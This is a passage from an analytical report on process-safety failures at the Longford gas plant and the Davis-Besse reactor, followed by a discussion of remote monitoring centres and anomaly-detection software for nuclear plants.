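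The panel also had no system for prioritising alarms. The low-flow alarm at 8.20 meant the plant had lost the oil that kept its exchangers warm, but Ward had no procedure that explained this or set out how to respond. The Commission thought the lack of priorities might explain why he did not respond properly.

The number of alarms that morning explains little by itself. Gas Plant 1's old panel raised relatively few. A newer control system for a liquids recovery unit raised one every few minutes for about an hour after that unit shut down. These alarms were distracting, but their rate was well below the benchmark of ten in ten minutes for an upset. Operators had learned over several years that an alarm from the absorbers needed no response, and fewer alarms that morning would not have changed that.

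### What the incoming shift did not know

When Ward took over the panel on Friday, the outgoing operator did not tell him that Absorber B was unusually cold or that its level was off the scale. Ward also did not learn that someone had already acknowledged the high-level alarm. The night supervisor did not mention the problem to the supervisor who relieved him.

The panel operators had written nothing in the log about conditions in the absorber, which had been abnormal almost constantly since Wednesday afternoon. Esso's rules required both a conversation at handover and a log entry, but operators said little about problems and often gave the log little attention. Managers at Longford and in Melbourne did not check the logs.

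The omission had an effect within half an hour. At 7.30 Ward, who did not know how much condensate was in the tower, had Rawson close the bypass around the faulty temperature valve, and the temperature fell by eight degrees. Notes about the valve were on a board for temporary faults, but one of the operators responsible for that part of the plant apparently did not know about it.

A more useful warning had come four weeks earlier, on 28 August, when the plant lost its oil flow in a similar way. That time a smaller amount of cold liquid passed through, and the vessels did not get cold enough to become brittle. Esso's manual required staff to report all incidents, however minor, but in practice they rarely reported a process upset unless it had injured someone or damaged equipment. Nobody reported this one. The Commission thought a report would probably have revealed both the danger and how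 to avoid it.

The sociologist Andrew Hopkins was an expert witness at the Commission, according to the University of Aberdeen's *Lessons from Longford*. His explanation, in his book of the same name, is that Esso's safety culture paid too little attention to the process itself and concentrated on injuries that kept people off work. The events of 28 August caused no such injuries.

### What the engineers could see from Melbourne

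Until 1991 the engineers were based in the nearby town of Sale and worked at Longford every day. Part of their job was surveillance, which meant checking that the plant stayed within safe limits. In the 1970s one engineer monitored the paper charts that recorded temperatures, levels and flows. Working on site also let the engineers see how operators ran the plant, and let operators ask them questions informally.

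After the move, the engineers visited often and could be reached by telephone. A data system called PIDAS also gave them current and past readings, but only from the computerised controls, which covered about 30% of the instruments in Gas Plant 1. The rest recorded on paper, and the operators threw the charts away after use.

Even the available data did little good, because nobody in Melbourne had the job of watching it continuously. Esso's Plants Surveillance Group, despite its name, mostly worked on engineering projects. Longford is therefore poor evidence about remote centres whose analysts follow live data.

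Operators and plant supervisors took over almost all the daily surveillance. They concentrated on immediate production and did not look for trends over days or weeks. A series of changes between 1993 and 1997 also made operators responsible for more of the troubleshooting. Between 1993 and 1998, the number of supervisors and associated staff fell from 25 to 17. Esso did not assess the risks of these changes or of the engineers' move, although it recognised in its own safety system that changes could create new hazards.

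### The dispute over the cause

At the Royal Commission, Esso blamed Ward and produced his training records to argue that he should have known how to handle the upset. In April 1999, operators at the plant held a sit-in after the company singled him out in its final submission, according to *Sit-in at Esso gas plant after worker blamed for explosion* (1999), from the openly partisan World Socialist Web Site. The Commission instead found that neither the operators nor their supervisors knew the danger of losing the oil flow, and that inadequate training was the direct cause. They also had no current procedure to follow.

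The Commission criticised Ward's response to the low-flow alarm. But training records show only that Esso had taught a course, and Lloyd's Market Association (2025) concludes that companies must measure whether operators can troubleshoot a plant during an upset. Another control room operator, Grant Cummings, testified that nobody had taught him the equipment's critical minimum temperatures in his 17 years with Esso (Spindler, 1999, *Gas commission highlights safety problems*).

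At its trial in 2001, Esso stopped blaming the workers and said it had not known of the hazard, according to *Esso Australia convicted of safety breaches in fatal gas explosion* (Marshall, 2001). This undermined its earlier case, because Esso could not have taught Ward about a danger it did not know existed. The jury convicted Esso on all 11 charges, and Cummins called the accident foreseeable.

Esso had missed a clear opportunity to discover the hazard. In a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, a team goes through each part of a plant and considers what would happen if, for example, there were no flow, a high level or a low temperature. All three occurred on 25 September. Esso budgeted for a HAZOP of Gas Plant 1 every year from 1995 to 1998 but never carried it out, and the Commission could find no satisfactory explanation. A smaller risk assessment in 1994 had left out these process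 faults, partly because the HAZOP was supposed to cover them. Esso then lengthened the interval between such assessments from three years to five, which delayed the next one from 1997 to 1999.

### How much the engineers' move explains

The production manager, Coleman, told the Commission that the move had not mattered, because engineers in Melbourne had the data and the plant manager was an engineer. Neither point is convincing, because the data was incomplete and nobody was assigned to watch it, and the plant manager was away when Wilson told him about the leak.

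The Commission concluded that regular surveillance by qualified engineers would "in all likelihood" have detected the cold absorber, the high levels and the habit of running with alarms on. Oil & Gas Journal's *Commission blames Esso for Longford disaster* (1999) includes among the findings that the engineers' transfer to head office reduced the amount and quality of supervision. Johnstone had little doubt that the lack of engineers on site contributed to the disaster.

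The engineers were close enough to help on the day. The pump was restarted more than three and a half hours after Rawson noticed the ice, which was long enough for an engineer to drive from Melbourne, and a telephone call would have taken minutes. But the staff did not see the ice as a reason to call. An engineer at Longford might have seen it without being asked, and would also have had all of Thursday to notice the problem with the absorber.

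It is less certain that the engineer would have recognised the danger. The Commission believed that resident engineers would have known the temperature limits of the steel, but they had not reliably passed this knowledge on while they were there. If Cummings spent all his 17 years at Longford, he worked alongside them for about ten. An old manual told operators to shut down the absorbers if the oil stopped flowing. They could have followed this instruction without understanding brittle steel, but the manual did not explain the hazard and had fallen out of use.

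The missing HAZOP matters more. The Commission found it "inconceivable" that such a study would not have revealed factors that contributed to the accident, a stronger claim than the one it made about surveillance. The move cannot explain why Esso skipped the study, because the company carried out HAZOPs on Gas Plants 2 and 3 in 1994, when its engineers were already in Melbourne. Had it done the study, Esso could have used the results to train the operators to isolate the absorbers themselves. An engineer on site would have been a valuable second chance to catch the problem, but would have had to recognise it without those results.

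By 2002 Esso had engineers at Longford during working hours from Monday to Friday and others on call. Johnstone wanted engineers on site around the clock, although the accident happened at midday on a Friday, when the new roster would have had them there. The state safety regulator, WorkSafe, was concerned that engineers might rotate too often to get to know the operators. It had seen both groups benefit from joint workshops, where operators learned more about why the plant was designed as it was and engineers learned how it ran in practice. ExxonMobil's *Sustainably improving process safety at our Longford Plants* describes a later team of operations, maintenance and engineering staff that reduced the number of alarms left on for more than 24 hours.

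## Davis-Besse: slow corrosion and warnings spread across departments

The fault at Longford became fatal in four hours. At Davis-Besse, the Ohio plant where a relief valve had stuck open in 1977, acid ate into the reactor's lid for several years while the plant kept producing electricity. Workers found the damage on 5 March 2002, before anyone was hurt. The regulator's inquiry, NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report*, concluded that the event was preventable. The operator, FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company (FENOC), had published its first investigation, *Confirmatory Action Letter Response* (2002), within about six weeks of the discovery.

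### How the acid reached the steel

The reactor's cooling water contains boric acid because boron absorbs neutrons and helps control the nuclear reaction. The lid, or vessel head, holds this water in at about 2,150 pounds per square inch. It is a dome of carbon steel 6.63 inches (17 cm) thick, with a thin stainless steel lining that protects it from the acid. Sixty-nine tubes called nozzles, each about four inches across, pass through the dome, most of them for control rods.

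The nozzles are made of a nickel alloy that can crack after years of stress in hot water. A long crack went through the wall of nozzle 3 and let coolant into the gap between the nozzle and the head's unprotected steel. Escaping coolant turns to steam and leaves its boric acid behind. Dry crystals barely corrode steel, but tests showed that a wet solution could remove about four inches a year, even when the leak was too small for the plant's instruments to measure. At that rate, acid would get through the head in about 20 months, less than the two years between refuelling shutdowns.

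In March 2002, contractors were repairing cracked nozzles during one of these shutdowns. As they withdrew their equipment, nozzle 3 tipped to one side, which should have been impossible with more than six inches of steel around it. Staff then found a cavity about 6.6 inches long and up to 5 inches wide that went all the way through the carbon steel, leaving only the lining, which was about 0.3 inches (8 mm) thick on average. The water had been pushing on this 20 to 30 square inch area of lining with a force of roughly 20 to 30 tonnes.

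The lining was not designed to hold that pressure. If it had torn, the reactor would have lost coolant through a hole in its lid. FENOC reported that its analysis did not predict a failure with the head in the condition staff found it. But the corrosion was still advancing, so the analysis does little to show that the reactor could have run safely for another year. *Lessons-Learned from Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, a US Department of Energy summary, classes the event as a near miss and notes that workers found the cavity "by chance".

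### The warnings in date order

Staff could inspect the head only when the reactor was shut down. Even then, they had to push a camera on a pole through small holes at the base of the steel structure surrounding it. While the plant was running, they relied on indirect signs in the containment, the sealed building around the reactor. Air coolers there collected any acid dust, and radiation monitors drew air through filters to detect leaks.

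Acid also leaked from flanges, the bolted joints that connect the nozzles to the machinery above. These leaks had been a familiar problem for years at reactors of this make. In 1991 staff at Davis-Besse found 21 leaking flanges and repaired 15.

| Date | Warning | Who handled it | Explanation they settled on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 shutdown | Acid deposits on the head, with only 50–60% of the surface open to inspection | A plant engineer, who wrote a report | Old flange leaks, harmless because the head was hot and the acid dry |
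| 1998 shutdown | Red-brown acid coming out of the inspection holes, and fist-sized clumps inside | An engineer from another system, with a contractor's camera crew | Old flange leaks again |
| October 1998 to May 1999 | Leakage of unknown origin up from less than 0.1 to as much as 0.8 gallons a minute, against a limit of 1 | Plant engineers, with a later review by an internal safety group | A relief valve whose pipework the plant had altered |
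| November 1998 to May 1999 | 17 cleanings of the air coolers | The coolers' engineer and cleaning crews | The same relief valve |
| Late 1998 to late 1999 | Monitor filters needing replacement weekly or even daily instead of monthly, with rust on them from May | Plant staff, who sent samples to an outside laboratory | Particles left in the air after the relief valve repair |
| June 1999 to May 2001 | 11 more cleanings of the coolers | The coolers' engineer and cleaning crews | Leaking flanges |
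| April 2000 shutdown | Deposits thick enough to trap the camera, and about 15 gallons of acid on the rim of the head | The coolant system's engineer, radiation protection staff and outage managers | Five leaking flanges, which staff repaired |
| 2001 | Filters lasting about three days in April and two in November | Plant staff, who moved the sampling point and removed one type of filter | None established |

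The two inquiries differ on the first of these signs. FENOC described the 1996 deposits as white and powdery, but the NRC task force reviewed videotapes from the same shutdown and saw some rust-coloured acid and light corrosion near one nozzle. The engineer's 1996 report also mentions rust or brown stains, which supports the task force's account.

The relief valve was a reasonable explanation at first. In October 1998 staff had altered the pipework so that any leakage through the valve escaped into the containment. They reversed the change in May 1999, and the leakage fell but remained three to five times its earlier average. The filters kept clogging, now with rust. The valve had leaked steam, which carries very little boric acid, so it had probably never accounted for all the acid on the coolers. Nobody at the plant appears to have checked this in 1999.

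Leaking flanges did not fit the evidence well either. Staff found no flange leaks in 1996 and only a minor one in 1998, yet the deposits grew. In 2000 they saw acid beneath the flange at nozzle 3 but none on the flange's vertical surfaces. They took this as a sign that the flange was leaking and left no record of considering whether the nozzle below it was the source.

The coolers alone would not have proved that a nozzle was leaking. They stopped needing extra cleaning in May 2001, although the leak continued, and FENOC could only guess why. The material on the filters was stronger evidence. The laboratory identified it as iron oxide, and engineers inferred from how fine it was that it came from a small steam leak. Together with the red deposits on the head, it suggested that coolant was corroding steel somewhere near the reactor.

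### A leak too slow for its alarm limit

The plant's operating rules allowed up to one gallon a minute of leakage from an unknown source, but none through the pressure boundary, which includes the nozzles. If staff identified a leak through the boundary, they had to shut the plant down immediately. The plant could therefore keep running as long as nobody had traced the leak to a nozzle.

A fixed limit also allowed large increases in leakage. In the operating cycle before the 1998 shutdown, leakage averaged 0.05 gallons a minute, so it could increase twentyfold before reaching the limit of 1 gallon a minute. FENOC's stricter criterion of 0.75 gallons still allowed a fifteenfold increase. After the relief valve repair, leakage reached at most about 0.3 gallons a minute, which was clearly anomalous for this plant but below both limits.

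An alarm set at three times the usual leakage would have caught the change, but it would also have led to more investigations of harmless valve leaks. Its usefulness also depends on how "usual" is defined. If a leak grows by 5% a month and the alarm compares each month with the average of the previous six, each reading will be only about 18% above that average. The alarm will never sound, even though the leak doubles about every 14 months. To catch such a leak, the alarm needs a fixed baseline from a period when the plant was sound. Software that looks for slow drift needs one for the same reason.

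Meanwhile, clogged filters put the leak detectors out of service hundreds of times between 1998 and 2002. If both sets of radiation monitors were unavailable, the rules required the plant to begin a shutdown within six hours. FENOC asked the NRC to relax this requirement, and in November 1999 the NRC agreed to apply it only when all three leak detection systems were out of service. The change made it easier to keep running the plant when nobody had found out why the filters were clogging.

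### From a written report to a closed file

Every US nuclear plant has a *corrective action programme*, a system for recording and resolving problems. The process starts when someone writes a report about a condition that may be wrong. Supervisors grade the report by severity and assign it to an owner, usually the engineer responsible for the equipment. The owner investigates the cause and proposes a remedy. The plant closes the report when the agreed actions are complete or the owner has justified doing nothing.

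A large plant writes thousands of these reports a year, so it cannot investigate each one deeply. The grade assigned to a problem determines how much effort it gets. Federal quality rules require a plant to correct all such problems, but to find the cause and prevent a recurrence only for significant ones. If a serious fault gets a low grade, the plant can therefore end up handling it as a minor repair.

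Some problems at Davis-Besse never entered the programme. Engineers told the NRC task force that whoever reported a problem often had to solve it, which discouraged overloaded staff from reporting. The engineering staff shrank from 218 in 1991 to 123 in 2001.

The task force also found significant problems that the plant had graded as routine. The plant similarly misclassified the cleaning of the head as decontamination, a job led by radiation protection staff, rather than as work important to safety. The cleaners therefore usually had no detailed instructions, although the plant's procedure required staff to remove the acid and evaluate any corrosion.

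Each report went to the owner of the affected equipment, so the symptoms were handled separately. The coolers' engineer could complete his task by having the coolers cleaned, and replacing a filter got the radiation monitor working again. Neither job required anyone to find the leak. The engineer who coordinated the boric acid programme also looked after several other systems, including high pressure injection. Three different engineers were responsible for the coolant system between 1995 and 2002. According to Nuclear Engineering International, FENOC later acknowledged that staff had recognised each problem but that "no collective significance was recognised".

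The 1996 report on the head noted that nobody could assess corrosion at the head's centre. The plant left the report open for nearly three years, then closed it without resolving the question, partly on the assumption that dry acid would do no harm. The 1999 report on the rusty filters called for a plan to search for the source at the next shutdown, but the task force found evidence only of routine inspections. A 2001 report mentioned a plan to find the leak but included no action that the programme would track to completion.

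After the shutdown in 2000, an evaluation stated that cleaning had revealed no damage to the head. But acid still covered part of the centre, and the task force found no sign that anyone had examined the metal there. The cleaning was recorded as completed "without deviations", and quality assurance auditors then praised it as thorough. They missed the error because they had relied on the written report and had not watched the cleaning or the videotapes.

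### Normalisation of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan introduced the term *normalisation of deviance* in her 1996 book on the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. It describes how a group comes to accept departures from expected performance as normal because earlier ones did no apparent harm. Engineers had not expected hot gas to damage the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets. When it did, the shuttles still returned safely, and the engineers gradually widened the range of damage they considered acceptable. Vaughan argued that they had mostly followed their organisation's rules and had not knowingly risked the crew's lives to meet a schedule.

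Much of what happened at Davis-Besse fits this description. As soon as a crew had cleaned the coolers, their engineer requested the next cleaning. Technicians began to schedule other jobs for days when crews would be inside the containment anyway. The plant had promised the NRC that it would repair every leaking flange, but its engineers developed a severity scale and left the milder leaks for a later shutdown. Each restart with acid on the head made the next one easier to accept.

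Unlike the Challenger engineers in Vaughan's account, who analysed the damage after each flight, staff at Davis-Besse often skipped the evaluations that their procedure required. They applied an old judgement about dry acid to deposits that were redder, thicker and harder to remove, without establishing that these larger deposits were safe.

Production pressure explains some decisions better. Wider openings around the head would have let workers inspect and clean the centre, and other plants with the same type of reactor began cutting them in the early 1990s. Davis-Besse first proposed the work in 1990, cancelled it in 1992, revived it in 1994 and then deferred it at least 11 times, mainly because of cost. In April 2000, workers took the cleaning equipment away after a day, without consulting the engineer in charge. The head went back on the reactor that day, as scheduled, and a manager told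 the task force that the schedule had influenced the decision to leave some of the acid on the head.

The plant had planned 30 hours of labour for cleaning the reactor head in 2000 but spent 282, and the workers received 16 times the planned radiation dose, so it was not simply avoiding work. The pressure to restart explains why the cleaning stopped, but not why engineers and managers thought it was safe to stop.

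Lack of knowledge is part of that explanation. Several engineers did not know about earlier cases at other plants in which acid had stayed wet and corroded steel much faster than expected. One said engineering staff had not known that red acid was a sign of corroding steel. Many at Davis-Besse had never absorbed a 1993 warning from the reactor owners' group that a leaking nozzle could corrode the reactor head. However, the group had also predicted that the damage would take at least six years to exceed the design code's limits.

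Some people at the plant did know that the colour mattered, however. In 1998 acid from a leaking valve had completely dissolved one steel nut and most of another. Training after that event covered the signs of corrosion, and the test included a question about them, but the course lasted only an hour and some of those who later dealt with the head did not take it. In May 2001 a Davis-Besse engineer presented the lessons at an industry workshop, with a last slide that read "May your boric acid always be white!" One lesson was that staff had failed to recognise red-brown deposits as a sign of major corrosion. At the time of the workshop, the head had been producing red acid since at least 1998.

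Normalisation therefore best explains why people at the plant tolerated the problems with the coolers and filters for so long. It depended on the mistaken belief that acid on a hot head stays dry, which made the deposits seem untidy but harmless. Pressure to restart mattered most in April 2000, when engineers had access to the head and might have found the damage with more time. More training alone would probably not have been enough, because some people who had taken the course still failed to recognise what the red deposits meant.

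### What the regulator knew

The NRC inspectors based at the plant knew about the leakage, the coolers and the rusty filters. Five consecutive inspection reports in 1999 covered related problems. The inspectors' supervisor at the regional office recorded the symptoms in a daily logbook for about three years, and said he raised most such issues at the office's morning meeting. Most of the senior managers later said they did not recall hearing about them.

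In April 2000 the senior inspector at the site learned that staff had found boric acid on the reactor head. He did not inspect it or tell his supervisor. He remembered white crystals, but not a large amount, and he trusted the plant's corrosion programme because he had given it a good review the year before. One of the plant's reports described the 15 gallons of red-brown acid and included photographs, but he was not sure which report he had read.

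There was another chance to follow up that report in February 2001, when an NRC team came to assess the corrective action programme. The team chose which problems to examine from a list of one-line summaries. The summary of this report mentioned acid leaking from the inspection holes but not its colour or quantity. The team relied on that summary and the plant's classification of the problem, and passed over it. Nobody in the regional office suggested looking at the leak.

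Davis-Besse also had a good reputation. Regional staff spent more time on plants already under closer supervision. The NRC's database of issues at Davis-Besse recorded the aggressive search for the source of the filter fouling, but not the iron oxide or the failure to find its source. In 1999 the NRC had closed the office it had created after Three Mile Island to study operating experience, and moved the work to other departments. The task force concluded that the agency had enough information to justify a focused inspection but never put it together.

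The inspection that exposed the cavity was meant to check for cracked nozzles. In 2001 another plant had found cracks running around its nozzles, which could have made a nozzle break off. The NRC asked the most vulnerable plants to inspect theirs by 31 December. FENOC wanted to wait until its refuelling shutdown in the spring, and the NRC began to prepare an order that would have stopped the reactor. It then accepted a compromise under which the plant ran until 16 February 2002 with extra precautions. The NRC could have stopped the plant but used that authority to negotiate the date, not knowing that a lining 0.3 inches thick was holding back the coolant.

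### Changes after the discovery

*Root Cause Analysis of the Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation* (Wood, McLaughlin and Loehlein, May 2002) gave FENOC's explanation that inadequate inspection had prevented early detection of the leak. This is true but incomplete. The inspections missed the centre of the head, but those in 1998 and 2000 also found enough red boric acid to justify a closer look before the reactor restarted.

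FENOC revised its corrosion procedure in the same month and for the first time listed nozzles made of the vulnerable alloy among the main places to check for leaks. Its restart plan included an independent review of the plant's safety culture. Performance, Safety, and Health Associates reported the findings the following April in *Safety Culture Evaluation of the Davis-Besse Nuclear Power Station* (2003). The plant restarted in March 2004 with a replacement head.

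The task force made 51 recommendations for the regulator, and NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force* records that senior managers endorsed all but two. The task force recommended that inspectors respond in stages as unexplained leakage rises, even below the legal limit. It also recommended regular inspections of corrosion programmes, closer attention to problems that plants leave unresolved for years, and better information for the teams that decide which reports to examine. In February 2003 the NRC ordered plants with the most vulnerable heads to examine the bare metal and test the nozzles with instruments at every refuelling, so that finding a leak no longer depended on someone recognising what the acid meant.

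## Remote monitoring centres for nuclear fleets

At Davis-Besse, leakage rose to several times its usual level without reaching the legal limit. At Longford, the engineers moved to Melbourne, but nobody there had the job of watching the plant's data. Analysts at a monitoring and diagnostics centre do that job, usually for many plants at once. They look for small departures from expected behaviour, days or weeks before a reading reaches an alarm limit.

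Control room alarms rarely catch such departures. Plants set alarm limits wide enough to avoid false alarms and allow for routine changes, so the alarms mostly catch readings that are grossly wrong, according to *An Applied Strategy for Using Empirical and Hybrid Models in Online Monitoring* (Al Rashdan, Abdel-Khalik and colleagues, 2020), a report for Idaho National Laboratory (INL). INL, a US government laboratory, has done much of the public research on alternatives.

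### How the software finds a small departure

Suppose a bearing in a large water pump runs at 55°C to 82°C, depending on the pump's load and the temperature of its cooling water. Its alarm is set at 95°C. An alarm set at 70°C would sound for much of the summer, but 70°C on a cool day at part load might be a sign of wear. To tell these cases apart, the software has to estimate how hot a healthy bearing would be in the same conditions.

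An analyst chooses a group of related sensors and a period when the pump was healthy. The software learns from that data how the readings move together, a method the industry calls *advanced pattern recognition*. If the bearing was already worn during that period, the software will treat the wear as normal. One common version of the method searches the healthy data for the moments most like the present and uses them to predict each reading. In Nuclear Engineering International, two employees of Curtiss-Wright, which sells such software, write that good models of this kind use only 20 to 30 sensors, because experts must select the data and review the results.

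The software then predicts each reading from the others. Farber and Agarwal (2024), in *Continuous Online Monitoring for Process Anomaly Detection and Predictive Maintenance*, describe a version from INL called "leave one variable out", in which the model never uses a sensor's own reading to predict it. Otherwise it could partly copy a fault into its prediction. The difference between the measured and predicted values is the *residual*:

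residual = measured value − predicted value

If the model predicts 66°C and the bearing is at 70°C, the residual is 4 degrees, although the bearing is still 25 degrees below its alarm. A hot bearing can still shrink the residual when the model leaves out the bearing's own sensor, because it also warms its oil. If the warmer oil raises the prediction to 68°C, the residual falls to 2 degrees.

Whether 4 degrees is a lot depends on how accurate the model normally is. Suppose its errors on healthy data have a standard deviation of 1 degree, and the analyst sets the limit at 3 degrees. If the errors follow a normal distribution, a healthy reading will exceed this limit about 0.135% of the time. Farber and Agarwal applied INL's software to data from more than 1,500 sensors at a nuclear plant. At one reading an hour each, 1,500 sensors would produce 36,000 readings and about 49 false flags a day.

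The software therefore tests whether the departure persists, for example by averaging the residual over 24 hours. If the hourly errors are independent, the average has a standard deviation of about 0.2 degrees (1/√24) and will almost never exceed 3 degrees by chance. But real errors are not always independent. A day hotter than any in the training data can make every prediction too low until evening.

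Suppose the residual was 1 degree eight days ago, 2 degrees four days ago and 4 degrees now. Its average over the last day is about 3.7, so the software sends the analyst a notice. The bearing will reach its alarm temperature in 50 days if it keeps warming by half a degree a day, but in about 11 days if the residual keeps doubling every four days. Saxena, Goldfarb and Clark, in *Unsupervised Causal Deep Learning-Based Anomaly Detection in Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, expect failures of this kind to follow the faster pattern, and think even a few days of warning could be enough to act on.

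### From the analyst to the plant

The analyst first has to rule out a bad sensor. In an interview with POWER, two GE managers described how the company's Atlanta centre, which mainly monitors gas turbines, handles flagged cases. The cases go into a queue, and a technician takes the next one and checks the data. The technician solves simple problems directly with the customer and passes harder ones to a specialist in an area such as compressors or combustion. Sensor failures are among the most common findings, while bearing failures are much rarer.

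The analyst would check the sensors near the pump's bearing. If the oil is also warmer than predicted, the bearing is probably hot. If every other reading matches its prediction, the thermometer may have drifted. The analyst then contacts the plant's system engineer, who is responsible for the pump and knows its recent history, such as whether a technician greased the bearing last week or the crew has changed the cooling flow.

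The system engineer can ask for an oil sample, have someone measure the vibration by hand, or write a report in the corrective action programme so that maintenance can plan a repair. If the temperature is rising quickly, the engineer calls the control room. *Process Anomaly Detection for Sparsely Labeled Events in Nuclear Power Plants* (2021), another INL report, notes that most anomalies need some investigation before they reach engineering, and that this can take a long time.

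At Palo Verde, a nuclear plant in Arizona, reviewers sort each anomaly on a dashboard as Acknowledge, Watch, Condition Report or Ignore. If they report that an anomaly is of no concern, the software becomes less sensitive to the same pattern in those sensors. This reduces repeated nuisance alerts but makes mistakes harder to correct. If an engineer wrongly dismisses a warning about a warm bearing, the software may not alert the next reviewer to the same problem.

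The monitoring centre can only advise the plant and has no stop authority. US rules reserve a reactor's controls for licensed operators, and the shift's managers decide whether to switch pumps or reduce power.

GE's managers explain in detail how their centre finds a problem, but not what happens if the customer disagrees or does not reply. An analyst can call again, or bypass the system engineer and call the shift manager. But because the notice is not an alarm, the industry's alarm standards set no deadline for answering it. Unless the utility has its own deadline, the pump keeps running until it triggers an alarm or someone at the plant decides to stop it.

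A utility could close this gap by setting default actions. It might require that an unanswered notice go to the shift manager after two days, and that the crew switch to the spare pump if the residual reaches 8 degrees. In the faster case, the residual would reach that level in four days, about a week before the bearing's alarm.

### What the operators have published

At the time of the interview, GE's centre had about 100 staff, who worked in three shifts around the clock and monitored about 1,000 power plants. After an unplanned shutdown, the centre aims to advise the customer within 20 minutes on the cause and whether a restart is safe. The managers claimed that customers do not yet know about more than half of the problems the centre identifies. They gave no count of false alerts.

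Duke Energy, a large US utility, has had a monitoring centre for its coal and gas plants for years. AVEVA's *Duke Energy Predictive Analytic Success Story*, a page from Duke's software supplier, claims that five analysts there use more than 11,000 models to cover 87% of the company's generating fleet. If each model raised one false alarm a month, each analyst, with 2,200 models, would have about 73 to review every day. At one false alarm a year, each analyst would have about six. The false alarm rate therefore determines whether such a small team has time to investigate alarms properly.

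Duke's best-known catch was a fault in a recently rebuilt steam turbine. According to EPRI Journal's *Getting the Right Information to the Right Person at the Right Time* (2018), the software detected a step in vibration so small that the plant's operators had not seen it. The centre's staff were concerned but thought the turbine might be settling in, so nobody acted until a second small step a month later. The staff then worked with the operators to take the turbine offline, and an inspection found that it was shedding small pieces of its blades.

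Duke's nuclear business has 11 reactors at six sites, with about 1,200 models across them, according to Reuters Events' *Nuclear wireless advances seen as a 'game changer' for analytics*. *Continuous Online Monitoring at Duke Energy Nuclear* (Lee, 2021) reports that Duke's monitoring detected a misaligned coupling early. It also describes four levels, the first of which is the centre's basic work of finding anomalies with existing sensors. The later levels add sensors chosen for particular failures, automatic diagnosis and estimates of how long a component will last.

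Dominion Energy, another US utility, began nuclear monitoring in spring 2021 at the Surry plant in Virginia, according to its presentation *Monitoring and Diagnostic Center*. Dominion expects to plan repairs earlier and service equipment less often, but gives no measured savings. Neither Lee nor Dominion gives the number of analysts, missed anomalies or false alerts.

Smaller operators can share a centre. The Texas power company Luminant already ran the Power Optimization Center for coal, gas and nuclear plants, according to Control Global's *Software and people skills enable M+D success* (2015). A U.S. Department of Energy project summary describes plans to extend the centre's platform to other companies' reactors. Carter (2023), in *Advanced Remote Monitoring and Diagnostics*, told the NRC that the project would provide round-the-clock monitoring and begin six-month demonstrations that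 November. His slides name the Susquehanna, Comanche Peak and Columbia plants.

The Curtiss-Wright employees describe two faults that forced Palo Verde to reduce power in 2017. In one, an air hose came off a valve on a feedwater heater, and in the other, a heater tube leaked. When the developers later ran their software on the stored data, it flagged both faults, and it found anomalies in the weeks before the leak led to a power reduction. But the developers knew that these periods contained faults, and Curtiss-Wright had agreed to sell the software. Two successes chosen afterwards also do not show how often the software would have raised false alerts in an ordinary month.

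Saxena and colleagues, from GE and the nuclear operator Constellation, ran a fairer test. Someone on a routine tour had found a feedwater pump close to failure, less than a month before a planned shutdown. The team collected ten months of hourly data from 35 channels, trained a model on periods without known problems, and ran it over all ten months. The model used the previous five hours of data to predict the next two. Plant experts checked the 13 periods it flagged against the plant's records and marked each as a true, false or late detection. This method shows false alerts as well as successes, although the data came from one plant and the test centred on one failure.

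### Separating a planned change from a fault

Many of the alerts in such tests come from deliberate plant operations. Saxena and colleagues mention planned power reductions, routine chemical dosing and maintenance on running equipment. If the crew reduces the pump's load, for example, the bearing takes time to cool, but a model that uses only the current load immediately predicts a lower temperature, so a healthy bearing will look too hot for the next hour or so.

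Anomaly detection is difficult during start-ups and power changes partly because they are rare. In *Subspace-Driven Learning for Anomaly Detection in Process Transients*, Yun, Jiang and colleagues expect machine learning to work very well at stable full power, because nuclear plants usually run that way and so produce plenty of data. Farber and Al Rashdan, who co-wrote the paper, had already addressed the same problem in an INL report, *Extending Data-Driven Anomaly Detection Methods to Transient Power Conditions* (2023).

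One solution is to use a model that takes account of earlier readings. Palo Verde's software does this with a neural network, which also uses on/off signals that indicate, for instance, whether one or two pumps are running. Curtiss-Wright claims that the software can handle start-ups without special rules. Idaho National Laboratory's *Data Architecture and Analytics* lists a different method among its planned accomplishments, one that tracks the plant's state and adjusts detection so that it does not report a normal change as an anomaly. It also lists an anomaly detection tool for both operations staff and monitoring centres.

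Raising the software's limit from 3 degrees to 10 during every start-up would reduce false alerts, but the software would then miss the warm bearing while the pump is under unusual strain. A better model of start-ups would reduce false alerts without missing the bearing, but it needs examples of healthy start-ups from the same equipment.

### Explaining an alert to plant staff

A system engineer who receives a notice also needs to know what it is based on. Al Rashdan and colleagues point out that users often cannot see the methods behind commercial pattern recognition products. INL has worked on this problem with PSEG Nuclear, using the system that supplies cooling water to the condensers at PSEG's plants. The project's display, VIPER, shows a diagnosis, the measurements that contributed most to it and how the current values compare with past ones. It also links trends to the operators' log,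 so a user can check whether a sudden change happened because someone switched off a pump.

Idaho National Laboratory's work with PSEG in 2023 included user evaluations meant to build users' confidence in such software, according to *Plant Modernization*, a list of the laboratory's reports. *Demonstration and Evaluation of Explainable and Trustworthy Predictive Technology for Condition-based Maintenance* (Walker, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes two kinds of follow-up study. At an event organised by PSEG, the researchers asked people what information they would need before trusting a recommendation. In a separate evaluation, participants thought aloud as they used the display, and the researchers measured their workload and situation awareness with standard questionnaires.

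Farber and Agarwal report that plant staff wanted the display to show the desired state next to the actual one and leave out unnecessary information. Newer engineers found the diagnosis clear and the display fairly easy to use, though they wanted better checkboxes. Both groups preferred a simple first screen with more detail underneath.

These findings are useful to designers, but clarity and ease of use do not establish that people make better decisions. An explanation can also make a wrong diagnosis more convincing. Suppose 14 of every 100 notices are real, as in the two-stage screening example, and explanations persuade engineers to accept an extra 20% of all notices, right or wrong. Per 100 notices, they would then act on about three more real faults and 17 more false alerts. To test whether an explanation helps, researchers would need to show people both correct and incorrect diagnoses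 and compare how often they accept each.

VIPER also includes a language model that answers questions about its diagnoses and maintenance records. In *Trustworthiness and Trust* (2025), Yamani, Jackson and colleagues warn that users may draw the wrong conclusion if they do not recognise an inaccurate answer. They reviewed 41 papers on trust in automation and AI, and found that nobody had yet studied how the particular risks of nuclear operation affect trust in language models. They were testing whether colours marking the system's confidence change people's behaviour, trust and eye movements, and planned to compare students with INL employees.

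### Local knowledge, lost habits and missing sensors

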